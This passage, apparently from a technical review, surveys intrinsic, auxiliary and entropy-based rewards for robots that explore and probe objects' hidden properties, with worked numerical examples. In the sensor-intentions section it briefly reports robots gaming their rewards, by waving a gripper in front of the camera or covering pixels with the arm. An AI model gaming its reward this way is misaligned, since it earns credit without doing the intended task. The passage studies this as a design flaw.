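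They then put the ball out of reach in half of the episodes. Dexter earned 0.8 if it found a distant ball and stopped, but its total fell to 0.4 if it went on to try to reach and grasp the ball. The learning program looked for a measurement that separated the successes from the failures, and found a boundary at 1.09 metres. With this information added to its state, Dexter learned not to reach for balls beyond the boundary.

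In a third stage, a person stood nearby and moved the ball closer whenever Dexter reached for it. Dexter learned to reach for distant balls again, but only when a large shape typical of a person was in view. Hart and colleagues interpret the gesture as communication because it shows the person what the robot is trying to get. The experiment shows only that the robot learned that reaching near a person often leads to contact with the ball. Its total reward rose above that of the first stage, partly because seeing the person counted as another new region worth 1, but its reward for touching the ball did not return to its first-stage level.

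The 2008 version rewarded only new discoveries, and each one earned more than the one before. Hart, Sen and Grupen report in *Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Manipulation* that the robot received 1 for seeing something new, 2 for touching it and 3 for a stable grasp. Their last experiment used a ball with a small blue patch. In a quarter of the episodes, Dexter could track the patch at once. In the rest, the patch was too small in the camera image, and Dexter learned to grab the ball and bring it closer until it could track the patch. Bringing the ball closer, like lifting the mug in the earlier example, earned no reward by itself.

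### Reward for a changing model

Once Dexter could track and touch things, Hart wanted it to learn where these skills would work. Hart (2009), in *An Intrinsic Reward for Affordance Exploration*, gave the robot a statistical model for each skill. The model recorded the position, speed and size of the things on which the skill had succeeded, as an average and a variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. After each action, the robot earned

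|variance now − variance before| − 0.05

The 0.05 is a penalty for acting, which the robot could avoid by doing nothing. A failed action left the model unchanged, so the robot received a reward of −0.05.

In an invented example, a model has a variance of 1 and the next success happens two standard deviations from the average. If the model contains five earlier successes, the variance rises by 0.39 and the robot earns 0.34. If it contains a hundred, the variance rises by only 0.03, and the robot would have earned more by staying still. This reward therefore fades even for things that remain unpredictable, unlike the playroom reward for the random lamp.

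Hart introduces the formula as a reward for reducing uncertainty, but it uses the absolute value of the difference, so the robot earns just as much when its uncertainty rises. The variance also comes from a general model of where a skill works, whereas later rewards for probing use the uncertainty in the robot's belief about a particular object.

Hart gave three demonstrations, each with 25 trials of 100 actions:

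- **A green table.** Dexter could track the table or touch it. After five or six actions, touching changed its model more than tracking did. After 20 to 30 actions, neither earned much.
- **Three moving balls.** After each action, the balls moved to new positions. The red one moved least and the blue one most, with variances that Hart gives as about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25. On average, Dexter reached for the red ball about 7 times before its model settled, for the yellow one about 20 times and for the blue one about 27 times.
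- **A new ball and a displaced one.** Dexter had only a red ball for the first 25 actions, and its reward soon became negligible. When a blue ball appeared, the robot switched to it. After 50 actions, the red ball moved by 25 centimetres, and Dexter went back to it until its model had settled again.

Hart describes the robot's behaviour in the third demonstration as a response to novelty and surprise. One formula produced both responses, with no separate term for either. But the evidence from hardware is thin, because only one of the 25 trials in each demonstration took place on the real robot. The other 24 used a simulator that drew its outcomes from the models learned in the real trial, so they can't show how much the results would vary if the physical robot started afresh.

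### Keeping play separate from the task

The playroom agent added its intrinsic reward to the external one. As the example of the mug and the marked route showed, such a sum can favour the wrong behaviour if one reward is too large. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) used a method called Scheduled Auxiliary Control, which avoids summing the rewards.

At every step, the program records the reward for the task, which is usually sparse, and auxiliary rewards for simple events, such as a touch, a movement of any object, or two objects appearing close together in the camera image. Each reward has its own policy, which learns to maximize only that reward. A scheduler decides which policy controls the robot, and in these experiments it could switch every 150 steps. Every policy learns from all of the recorded data, including data collected while another policy was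 in control.

Suppose the task is to put a block in a box. The policy for moving objects may push the block into the box by accident, and the task policy can learn from that event even though it wasn't in control. An auxiliary reward can therefore change what the robot experiences during training, but it never counts towards the task policy's score, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many touches are worth one block in the box.

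The scheduler can learn which sequences of policies tend to lead to the task reward, or it can choose policies at random. Riedmiller and colleagues explain that choosing at random works better than one might expect because a policy that has just moved an object leaves the arm next to it, a good starting point for the policy that tries to lift it. Each policy also trains on the situations the others leave the robot in, so it learns to start from any of them.

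With this method, simulated arms learned to stack objects and tidy a table from sparse rewards, and a real arm learned from scratch. The designer must still be able to calculate every auxiliary reward at every step. *What, not how* (2020), which describes the method in connection with an insertion task, points out that several simple rewards are easy to obtain on a real robot. Deciding whether two objects are close together takes more equipment, because a program must first identify and locate them in the images.

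### Moving a patch of colour

In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) removed the need to identify objects by basing the auxiliary rewards on changes in raw sensor readings. They kept the scheduler and the separate policies.

The program first turns each sensor reading into a single number z with a known minimum and maximum. A touch sensor already supplies such a number. For a camera image, the program keeps only the pixels in a chosen range of colours and calculates their average position, once across the image and once up and down. It then applies one of two formulas:

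- target reward: 1 − |z − target| / (maximum − minimum)
- change reward: ±(z now − z before) / (maximum − minimum)

In the experiments, the target was the minimum or the maximum. The sign in the change reward determines whether the robot is rewarded for increasing or decreasing z. One camera and one colour therefore give four change rewards, for moving the colour left, right, up and down. Neither formula refers to a block, but if the block is the only thing of that colour, the robot has to act on it to earn much reward.

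A change in the wrong direction gives a negative reward, so the robot gains nothing by moving the colour back and forth. When Hertweck and colleagues removed the negative reward, the robot collected reward by moving its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. The simulated bicycle had collected reward in much the same way by riding in circles.

Even with the negative part in place, the robot stopped learning to handle the block when too much of the background had the same colour. Instead, it shifted the average by covering pixels with its arm. This worked because the reward depends on where the colour appears in the image, which the robot can change without moving the object.

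The main tests used a robot arm over a basket 20 centimetres square that held a 5-centimetre block. The task reward was 1 if the grasp sensor was active and the gripper was at least 15 centimetres up, and 0 otherwise. For stacking, it was 1 only if one block lay properly on the other and the gripper was open. In the ball-in-a-cup task, it was 1 if the robot caught the ball.

| Task | Robots gathering data | Episodes to learn it |
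|---|---|---|
| Lift a block, simulated | 64 | about 4,000 each |
| Stack two blocks, simulated | 64 | about 20,000 each |
| Lift a block, real | 1 | about 9,000, or 6 days |
| Ball-in-a-cup, real | 1 | about 4,000, or 3 days |

The simulated robot never learned to lift or stack with the task reward alone. It learned to lift faster with a conventional shaped reward for reaching and grasping than with the auxiliary rewards, but the shaped reward required the block's exact position. A real robot could estimate that position only with calibrated cameras and an extra program.

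The auxiliary rewards on the real arm were the four for moving the colour and two for switching the touch sensor on and off. The robot first pushed the block around, then found that it could push the block to the side of the basket. After the first successful touches, it quickly learned to grasp and lift the block.

The same four colour rewards were enough for ball-in-a-cup. They led the robot to swing the ball about, some swings ended in a catch, and the task policy learned from those catches. Unlike the arm that Kober and colleagues describe, the robot needed neither a human demonstration nor a hand-corrected reward, though it took far longer to learn. It did need a motion-capture system to detect catches, but the policy received only the camera images and the robot's own joint readings. The researchers who trained this robot say that the catch reward alone would not have been enough, but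 they report the comparison without auxiliary rewards only for the simulated tasks.

Their method also drops the distinction that Dexter's reward depended on. In one simulated test, they used 22 auxiliary rewards, including some for moving the arm's joints to the ends of their range, which would have earned Dexter nothing. Rewarding these movements did no harm because the policy for lifting had its own reward and the scheduler could learn which of the other policies were worth running.

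### What the programmer still chose

Hart and Grupen, not Dexter, set the order of the stages, putting looking before touching. They also presented the objects and chose which controllers were available at each stage. One can object that the robot discovered only what its programmers had arranged for it to discover.

Hart and Grupen agree that the programmer structures the situation at each stage, but they reject the objection because the robot learns its own strategy for dealing with each situation. They compare the programmer's structuring to the support a teacher gives a learner at the start, and they later widened the range of objects and positions so that Dexter had to adapt its programs. In the 2006 paper, Hart and colleagues had answered a similar worry about teachers who direct a robot's attention. They consider this a useful way to convey information because the robot still has to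 work out how the information relates to its own sensors and movements.

The reply is fair about strategy, because nobody told Dexter to search only when there was nothing to track, or to bring a ball closer to see a mark on it. But Dexter had at most four actions to choose from in SearchTrack, and the controllers already knew how to follow a patch or close a hand. This is largely why 25 episodes were enough for ReachTouch. Hertweck and colleagues' robot had to learn its movements from much lower-level commands and needed about 9,000 episodes to lift a block. Hart and Grupen's hope for robots that learn over long periods with little human guidance therefore goes well beyond what Dexter demonstrated. Hart says that he supplied the states and actions for the 2009 demonstrations, and that he was still working on ways for the robot to set its own exploration problems.

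People also had to choose which signals to reward. Singh and colleagues built in an interest in light and sound, arguing that such events don't belong to any specific task and would be useful in many environments. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to pick the range of colours, usually from a rough idea of what the objects look like. To test how much this choice matters, they added up the rewards for many colour ranges. The real robot then learned to lift a series of objects with different colours and shapes, though its success rate dropped after each change of object until it had adapted.

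A broad choice of signals makes a reward less specific to one object, but it doesn't cover every property a person might want to know about. For example, Dexter earned a reward of 1 for a firm grip on a ball, whether the ball was heavy or light.

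## 2016 to 2019: rewarding a correct answer about a hidden property

Dexter would have had a reason to find out what two balls weighed if it had been rewarded for naming the heavier one instead of for gripping one. In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents by rewarding them for correctly answering questions that they couldn't settle by looking, such as which of four similar blocks was the heaviest. The paper first appeared in November 2016, and most of the team worked at the laboratory DeepMind.

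### Free to probe, paid to answer

At every step, the agent chooses between probing actions, such as pushing a block, and report actions, which state an answer and end the episode. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, and running out of time without answering −2. Probing actions earn nothing, and the agent chooses how many to take before answering.

There is no penalty for a push either. As with lifting the mug to learn whether it was full, the only drawback is that discounting shrinks a later reward. A correct answer after ten pushes is worth 0.60 with γ = 0.95 and 0.90 with γ = 0.99. Denil and colleagues used both values to vary how much the reward shrank while the robot gathered information.

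Discounting shrinks the penalties too. In the four-block task, which had a limit of 100 steps, a penalty of −2 at step 100 counts for only about −0.01 at the start if γ = 0.95. A blind guess among four blocks has an expected reward of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so an agent that couldn't tell the blocks apart would do better to stay silent. With γ = 0.99, the late penalty still counts for −0.74, and guessing is the better choice. The trained agents rarely ran out of time, so they evidently learned to answer anyway. But a designer who adds a penalty for silence should check how large it is after discounting.

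### How long to go on pushing

A smaller problem shows how the discount factor sets the length of an investigation. Suppose there are two boxes, each equally likely to be the heavier one. A push gives a hint that is correct 80% of the time (an invented figure). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Answering at once has an expected reward of 0. If the agent pushes once and then names the box the hint points to, its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The reward comes one step later, so with γ = 0.95 the plan is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

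A more careful agent could keep pushing until one box leads by two hints. To find the value V of this plan, take the pushes in pairs. Both hints are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. In the remaining 0.32 of cases they cancel out, and the agent is back where it started, two steps later. So

V = γ² × (0.64 − 0.04 + 0.32 × V)

which gives

V = 0.6γ² / (1 − 0.32γ²)

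With γ = 0.95, V is 0.76, so the extra pushes are worth the delay. With γ = 0.6, V is 0.24 and a single push is worth 0.36, so the agent should answer after one push. The two plans are equally good when γ is about 0.80.

The same method gives the values for longer leads:

| When the agent answers | Average pushes | Correct answers | Value, γ = 0.6 | Value, γ = 0.95 | Value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
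| At once | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one push | 1 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| When one box leads by two | 2.9 | 94.1% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| When one box leads by three | 4.8 | 98.5% | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| When one box leads by four | 6.6 | 99.6% | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

With γ = 0.95, a lead of three is slightly better than a lead of two (0.762 against 0.761), so a learner would have little reason to prefer either. With γ = 0.99, the best plan is to wait for a lead of four. The agent makes one push or nearly seven depending on γ, which many designers treat as a technical setting.

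The penalty for a wrong answer also matters. If a wrong answer earned a reward of 0, as in the example of the full or empty mug, a blind guess would be worth 0.5 on average. With γ = 0.6, one push followed by an answer would be worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the agent would do best to answer without touching either box.

The textbook problem of this kind is called Tiger, and *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) uses it as a running example. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door and −100 for opening the tiger door. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the indicated door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds that agree, the agent is 97% sure and the expected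 reward of opening is about 6.7.

*Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the best policy for Tiger when the game is played once or forever. The agent listens until its belief passes a fixed threshold, then opens a door. Requiring a certain lead in the two-box problem also sets a threshold on belief, because a lead of two always means a probability of 0.94, whether it took two pushes or twenty.

### Which block is heaviest?

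Denil and colleagues trained agents that had to find such stopping rules by trial and error. In their first task, Which is Heavier, four blocks of equal size stood in a line and could move only up and down. The agent had four probing actions, which each applied the same vertical force to a different block, and four report actions, one for each block. A light block moves more than a heavy one under the same force. The policy was a neural network with memory, which it needed to compare a block with those pushed earlier.

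The simulator randomly chose new masses for every episode, so a block's colour or position did not indicate its mass. Otherwise, the agent could have learned to answer correctly without pushing anything.

A number β controlled the difficulty. In each episode, the simulator picked one block at random to be "heavy" and drew its mass, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a Beta(β, 1) distribution, which has an average of β/(β + 1). It drew the masses of the other three from a Beta(1, β) distribution, which has an average of 1/(β + 1). The averages are 0.91 and 0.09 for β = 10, and 0.75 and 0.25 for β = 3. One of the other three blocks is the heaviest in about 12% of episodes with β = 3, and in fewer than one in 50,000 with β = 10.

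That difference should affect how an agent searches. An agent that has found a heavy block can be almost certain that no other block is heavier when β = 10, but has more reason to test the rest when β = 3. Denil and colleagues took this prediction from best-arm identification, a well-studied problem in statistics in which an experimenter looks for the slot machine with the highest payout. Nobody gave the agents this theory, and they also had to discover that a block's movement was relevant to the answer.

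Denil and colleagues trained three agents at each of β = 3, 5 and 10, with γ = 0.95. Overall, the agents answered correctly in 96.3% of test episodes. With β = 10, they seemed to search for a single heavy block and answer as soon as they found one, which takes about two pushes on average. With β = 3, they strongly avoided answering before making four pushes.

An agent needs at least four pushes to touch every block. The published comparison counts pushes but doesn't show which blocks the agents pushed, so some may have pushed one block twice and skipped another. Still, the theory predicts the shift towards longer episodes.

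An agent could produce this result by learning one fixed number of pushes for each level of difficulty. To see whether agents also responded to the blocks in front of them, Denil and colleagues trained more agents with γ = 0.99 and compared episodes of the same agent. The agent took longer when the two heaviest blocks had similar masses. This trend was clear, though episode lengths varied a lot even for similar differences in mass. In the two-box example, a run of conflicting hints also makes the agent take longer, because the evidence doesn't clearly favor either box.

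The agents did not reach perfect scores on the harder settings, where the two heaviest blocks sometimes weighed almost the same. They did about as well from camera images as from the blocks' exact heights, but training from images was much slower because the simulator had to draw them.

### How many pieces are in the tower?

The second task, Towers, used a stack of five blocks that looked the same at the start of every episode. The simulator invisibly joined some of the blocks together, and the agent had to say how many separate objects there were, from one to five. Each number came up equally often, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right 20% of the time.

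Denil and colleagues gave the agents two ways to disturb the tower. Some agents could apply a force to any block in one of four horizontal directions. Others controlled a large ball, called the fist, that could knock the tower over. Both kinds learned to answer almost perfectly. The agents with the fist learned fastest, even though they could touch the blocks only indirectly. Denil and colleagues suggest this is because the fist can move several blocks at once.

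A tower takes time to collapse, so the agent also has to decide when it has seen enough to answer. To test whether an agent had just learned to answer after a fixed number of steps, Denil and colleagues trained it with 0.1 seconds between actions, then reduced the interval to as little as 0.01 seconds. At the shortest interval, the tower took ten times as many steps to fall.

The trained agent took about the same number of seconds to answer over most of the range of step lengths, so it took up to ten times as many actions when the steps were shorter. Its accuracy dropped only slightly. An agent that counted steps would have answered while the tower was still falling. The fist had no action for standing still, so the agent had to keep moving it while waiting for the blocks to separate.

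This rules out counting steps, and Denil and colleagues conclude that the agent waited for an informative observation. A cruder rule would also fit the result, such as answering once the highest block had dropped to a certain level, whether or not the pieces had separated. Testing the agent on towers that take different lengths of time to separate could distinguish the two explanations.

### Random pushes as a baseline

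A correct answer doesn't show that an agent chose its pushes well, because random pushes can also reveal the answer. The natural comparison is therefore with an agent that pushes at random.

In the four-block task, random pushing would mainly waste time. An agent that pushes the blocks in order has touched all of them after four pushes, and a correct answer is then worth 0.95⁴ = 0.81 with γ = 0.95. If it picks a block at random each time, it needs 8.3 pushes on average to touch all four, and a correct answer is then worth 0.66 on average. Its final answer can be just as accurate, but if a robot gets only a few pushes and some of them reveal nothing, random pushing will also make its answers worse.

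In *Estimating Mass Distribution of Articulated Objects using Non-prehensile Manipulation* (Kumar, Ha and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm had to estimate each link's share of a chain's total mass. The chain had two or three rigid links joined by hinges, and the arm pushed it across a flat surface. The robot could not pick the chain up, and saw it only after the chain had come to rest.

Many pushes give the robot little information under these conditions. A gentle push may move the chain too little to measure. A hard push may spin a light chain around several times, leaving it in much the same position as a weaker push would. If the hinge doesn't bend, the chain moves like a single solid object, which makes it hard to tell how the mass is divided between the links.

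Kumar and colleagues used two neural networks. One, the policy, chose where and how fast to push. The other, the predictor, estimated the mass shares from the pushes so far and the positions in which the chain came to rest. After each push, the policy earned

1 − k × (sum of the errors in the estimated shares)

where k is a constant that keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Suppose the true shares of two links are 0.2 and 0.8 and the predictor estimates 0.35 and 0.65. The errors add up to 0.3, so the reward is 0.7 if k is 1. If the next push improves the estimate to 0.25 and 0.75, that push earns 0.9.

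This differs from the scheme of Denil and colleagues in two ways. First, the robot has no report action and can't stop early, because the predictor gives an estimate after every push and the number of pushes is fixed. Second, a nearly correct estimate earns more than a poor one, so the robot gets a useful signal from the start of training, before any of its estimates are exactly right.

The policy and the predictor depend on each other, so Kumar and colleagues trained them in turn. They first trained the predictor on random pushes. They then held it fixed while the policy learned to choose pushes that reduced its errors, and afterwards retrained the predictor on the new pushes. After six rounds, further training made little difference. These are the errors in simulation, in percent:

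| Chain | Range of link masses | Random pushes | Learned pushes, one round | Learned pushes, six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 0.1 to 1 | 14.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 links | 1 to 10 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| 2 links | 0.1 to 10 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 12.0 |
| 3 links | 0.1 to 1 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| 3 links | 1 to 10 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 16.0 |
| 3 links | 0.1 to 10 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 23.9 |

The predictors in the "random" and "one round" columns trained on equal amounts of data, so the gap between them is the fairest measure of what the learned pushes added. The gap is clear for two links but small for three. Six rounds of training cut the error by 48% to 59%, depending on the row, but also used more data. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because doubling the number of random pushes made almost no difference. Part of the improvement may come from the predictor, whose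 input by the end was a narrower and more familiar set of pushes.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on a physical UR10 robot arm. They built two-link chains that looked identical but contained five different pairs of weights, and trained a small extra network to tell the five apart. They collected 150 episodes with random pushes and another 150 with learned ones. The network was right 40.74% of the time with random pushes and 81.4% with learned pushes, compared with 20% for guessing. These figures match 11 and 22 correct answers out of 27, so the test set may have been small. The learned policy tended to push the chain so that it bent at the hinge, although the reward had no term for the hinge.

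### The same kind of puzzle for people and an agent

People probe objects too, and psychologists have measured how well they do it. In *Intuitive Experimentation in the Physical World*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) had volunteers play with four pucks in a simulated world like an air hockey table. The pucks could differ in mass, and some pairs attracted or repelled each other. Volunteers could drag, shake or throw a puck with the mouse.

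In the second of two experiments, 40 volunteers knew before each 30-second trial whether they would have to compare the masses of two pucks or identify the force between them. The bonus for a correct answer fell from 10 cents at the start of the trial to 5 cents at the end, so volunteers had to weigh answering sooner against being more certain, much as an agent with a discount factor does. With three possible answers, a blind guess at the start was worth 3.3 cents on average, while a certain answer at the end was worth 5.

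The volunteers probed the pucks differently depending on the question. Two people who didn't know the question watched the recordings and classified the actions. In the cases where they agreed, volunteers shook a puck 137 times when the question was about mass and 4 times when it was about force. They moved one puck close to another and held it there 73 times for mass and 486 times for force. Shaking shows how sluggishly a puck responds, and a force between two pucks is strongest when they are close together.

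These volunteers were right about mass 61% of the time and about force 73% of the time. Bramley and colleagues also showed recordings of the volunteers' trials to other people. Viewers asked the same question as the volunteer they watched did as well on force but were right about mass only 50% of the time. Viewers asked the other question were right 46% of the time on mass and 57% on force. The drop from 73% to 57% suggests that the recordings contained less useful evidence about force when the volunteer had been investigating mass.

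The lower score on mass among viewers with the same question is harder to explain, since they saw the same evidence. Bramley and colleagues suggest that it helps to know where one's own hand is about to move the puck. If so, an observer who only watches a robot's probing may learn less from it than the robot does.

In *Active physical inference via reinforcement learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a similar world and compared its behaviour with these results. At each step, the agent could choose a puck, a direction and one of many styles of movement, giving 645 possible actions. It earned rewards for reducing uncertainty about the masses or the forces, and never had to give an answer.

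Li and colleagues tested the trained agents in 20 new episodes, half aimed at mass and half at force. On average, an agent gained 3.1 bits of information about the property it had trained to investigate and 2.7 bits about the other one. (One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.) The difference was statistically significant but not large. One reason it wasn't larger may be that almost any way of moving a puck reveals something about its mass, as Bramley and colleagues found with people.

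The agent that investigated mass chose a bouncing movement with sudden changes of direction most often, which Li and colleagues liken to the shaking and knocking in the human data. The agent that investigated forces chose a smooth movement most often, which they liken to bringing two pucks together. They call these similarities "hints", which seems right, because they compared the agents' most frequent movement styles with human strategies but didn't sort the agents' actions into the types used for people. The results also can't show that people learn to probe from the same kind of reward.

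### What the trainer had to supply

Denil and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and left out arms and hands so that they could study how an agent gathers information without also making it learn dexterous movement. An agent that can apply a force directly to the centre of a block doesn't have to reach it first, and can't drop or break it. The agents with the fist faced a task somewhat closer to a robot's, but they only had to steer a ball.

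Each agent also learned to answer only one question. An agent trained on Which is Heavier has no action for reporting which block is lightest, even though its pushes may have revealed that too. Denil and colleagues say they did not address how an agent could use its findings to answer new questions or solve new tasks. They wonder, for example, whether an agent could learn to compare masses with a scale. They also did not try to reduce how much training their agents needed, which would matter far more on a physical robot.

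Kumar and colleagues showed that a probing policy can work on a real robot, but they had to train a separate network for each type of object. Their robot also estimated only how the mass was distributed, so it needed the total mass to calculate the weight of each link. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method assumes the agent can simulate its world accurately, because their program calculated the reward by comparing the pucks' movements with simulations of every possible combination of masses and forces.

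The trainers also needed to know the right answers in advance. Denil and colleagues' simulator set the masses itself, and Kumar and colleagues calculated each reward from the true mass shares. For the tests on the physical arm, they put known weights into the links. These values are privileged information, meaning they are available during training but not when the robot is used. A trained robot can push an unfamiliar box and report whether it is heavy, but someone would have to weigh the box for the robot to keep learning from it under the same reward.

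## 2019 to 2026: probing for what a task needs to know

A robot can keep learning about unfamiliar boxes without anyone weighing them if a program calculates its reward from how certain its beliefs are, not whether they are right. But the robot may become certain of something false, or of something irrelevant to its task. In 2025, a group at the University of Edinburgh dealt with irrelevant facts by measuring how much misjudging each property hurt the robot's performance on a task, and rewarding the robot only for the accuracy the task required.

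### Entropy as a reward

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a belief with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

measured in bits. Entropy is 0 when one answer has a probability of 1, and highest when all answers are equally likely: 1 bit for two answers, 2 bits for four. The reward for a probing action is H(before) − H(after).

For two boxes, with a push that gives a correct hint 80% of the time, the rewards are as follows:

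| Hints so far | Belief in the favoured box | Entropy in bits | Reward for the latest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 | none yet |
| One | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two that agree | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two that disagree | 0.50 | 1 | −0.28 |

If the second hint contradicts the first, the robot loses exactly the reward it got for the first. Hart's reward for a changing model would have been positive for both hints, because it ignored the sign of the change. The second push still has a positive expected reward, 0.18, because the hints agree 68% of the time.

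Without discounting, the rewards for a whole episode add up to

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H₍T−1₎ − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

The intermediate entropies cancel, so the total reward depends only on the robot's first and last beliefs. The robot can't get more reward by becoming certain, then doubtful, then certain again.

This looks like the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, with −H as the potential and γ = 1. Their theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, which would mean adding a final bonus of H_T when the robot stops. Every plan would then receive the same total bonus, H₀. An entropy reward leaves out that final bonus, so a robot that ends up more certain receives more, and the reward can change which plan is best.

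As long as the robot's model is right, a push never raises the entropy on average. A robot with no other reward therefore has no reason to stop pushing, unless the designer penalizes each push or sets a time limit.

### Planning with rewards on beliefs

Planners usually model this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the reward depends on the true state and the action. The robot doesn't know the state, so it averages the reward over its belief. Entropy can't be written as such an average because it depends on the belief itself.

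*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) removed this restriction by letting the reward be a function of the belief, written ρ. In one of its examples, a robot searches for a hidden object. Once the robot has visited every possible location but one, it knows where the object is without having seen it, but a reward for seeing the object would give it nothing for knowing this.

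Standard planning algorithms rely on the fact that the best available return, plotted against the belief, forms a convex curve, which sags in the middle and rises towards certainty. The algorithms can therefore build the curve from straight lines, taking the highest line at each point. Araya-López and colleagues proved that the curve stays convex if ρ is convex, as negative entropy is. They replaced the entropy curve with a set of its tangents and showed that the resulting error is bounded, even though the entropy curve becomes infinitely steep at certainty. Existing algorithms then needed only small changes.

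Their entropy reward depends on how certain the robot is at each step, rather than on how much that certainty has changed. With two boxes, the robot would receive 0.28 for each step at a belief of 0.8 and 0.68 for each step at 0.94. This suits a patrol that never ends, but in a task where a report ends the episode, it would teach the robot to delay its report, just as a reward for being near a target can teach a robot never to reach it.

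A designer can also keep the ordinary kind of reward by having the robot choose a prediction along with its physical action at each step and rewarding it if the prediction is right. With 1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0 at even odds, 0.6 at a belief of 0.8 and 0.88 at 0.94. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) proves that this formulation is equivalent to one with rewards on beliefs, if those rewards are built from straight lines. One can convert a problem and a policy in either form into a problem and a policy in the other with exactly the same value.

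Rewarding certainty is therefore equivalent to rewarding correct answers, but only for expected values calculated from a correct belief. Scoring actual predictions requires the true answers, whereas calculating entropy requires only the robot's belief.

### Confident mistakes and useless facts

Suppose the left box is lighter but stands on a rough patch of floor, which makes it seem heavier with every push. The robot doesn't account for the patch and treats each hint as 80% reliable. After four pushes, it assigns a 99.6% probability to the left box being heavier. Its entropy has fallen to 0.04 bits, so it has earned 0.96 of the 1 bit of reward available. Naming the left box would have earned −1 under the reward that Denil and colleagues used for Which is Heavier.

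The other weakness is that every bit of information earns the same reward, whatever it is about. If each box has one of eight equally likely serial numbers on its underside, turning a box over to read its number earns 3 bits, while finding out which box is heavier earns 1.

Araya-López and colleagues anticipate the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should reward achieving that end. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as when a robot patrols or explores an area without anyone knowing beforehand what it will find. This is a good reason to reward a patrolling robot for certainty, but a weak one when the task is already known.

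Many designers add the two kinds of reward, as (task reward) + w × (information gained), and tune the weight w by hand. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that w needs no tuning. They derive a weight of exactly 1, with information measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as a single process of approximate probabilistic inference. In one simulated grid world, they report a success rate of 66.5%, compared with 2.5% without the information term.

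Their own comparison of weights gives less support to fixing w at 1. A weight of 0.5 earned the most task reward in three of five environments, and in one of those three they found that a weight of 1 made the agent explore too much. Even with w set to 1, the designer still chooses a trade-off through the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward and cost by ten leaves the task unchanged but makes information count for a tenth as much relative to them.

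In the two-box example, the robot can explore too much. Suppose one box leads by two hints and there is time for one more push. The lead will then be three or one, so the robot will name the same box either way and the push can't improve its answer. The push still lowers the entropy by an average of 0.065 bits (0.045 nats). With a weight of 1, the robot will make this push whenever the penalty for it is less than 0.045.

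### Choosing probes without learning a policy

A robot can calculate which probing action to take next if it has only a few to choose from and their reliability has been measured. Kruzliak, Hartvich and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Learning of Physical Object Properties Through Robot Manipulation*, did this with a robot arm and 17 household objects. The robot could photograph an object to guess its category, photograph it to guess its material, poke it and listen, squeeze it, or lift it to weigh it. It could take each action once.

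The robot's belief was a Bayesian network, a set of probability distributions linked so that evidence about one property changes the estimates of the others. It covered ten categories, eight materials, elasticity, density and volume. An object that looks like a mug probably has the volume of a mug, and the robot could use that volume and a measured weight to estimate density. The researchers took the starting values from an online shop and the technical literature.

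A user picked the property of interest. The program then estimated how much entropy each remaining action would leave and chose the action with the largest expected reduction. It stopped when no action had a positive expected gain.

Some of the program's choices were indirect. For example, it always weighed an object first when asked about its material. The two actions aimed at identifying material had an average accuracy of 24% for photographs and 10% for sounds, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among eight materials. Density separates metal (about 7,900 kilograms per cubic metre) from foam (about 92), but is less useful for telling glass (2,600) from ceramic (2,300).

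Kruzliak and colleagues included trick objects, such as a real and a plastic banana and two identical-looking sponges, one of which they had hardened. When asked about a sponge's elasticity, the program first identified the object's category from a photograph and then squeezed the object. Squeezing the hardened sponge revealed its stiffness, which was not visible in the photograph.

On average, the program reduced uncertainty about the category more effectively than random choices did. Every run in the comparison included all five actions, so the gain came mainly from taking the useful ones early. Kruzliak and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, which for a single true answer is −log₂ of the probability the robot assigns to that answer. Cross-entropy is high when the robot is confident but wrong. For example, the robot misled by the rough floor has an entropy of 0.04 bits but a cross-entropy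 of 8 bits. The program also did better than random choices on this measure.

This is a good case for planning over reward learning. The robot needed no training episodes to learn a policy, and a user could ask about a different property without retraining it. But people had to supply the actions and their error rates, as well as the tables of reference values. The program also planned only one action ahead, and its stopping rule works only because the expected gain is approximated, since an exact calculation never gives a negative value. Kruzliak and colleagues name learned exploration strategies as a promising next step, and acknowledge that an expert policy would be a harder baseline to beat than random choice.

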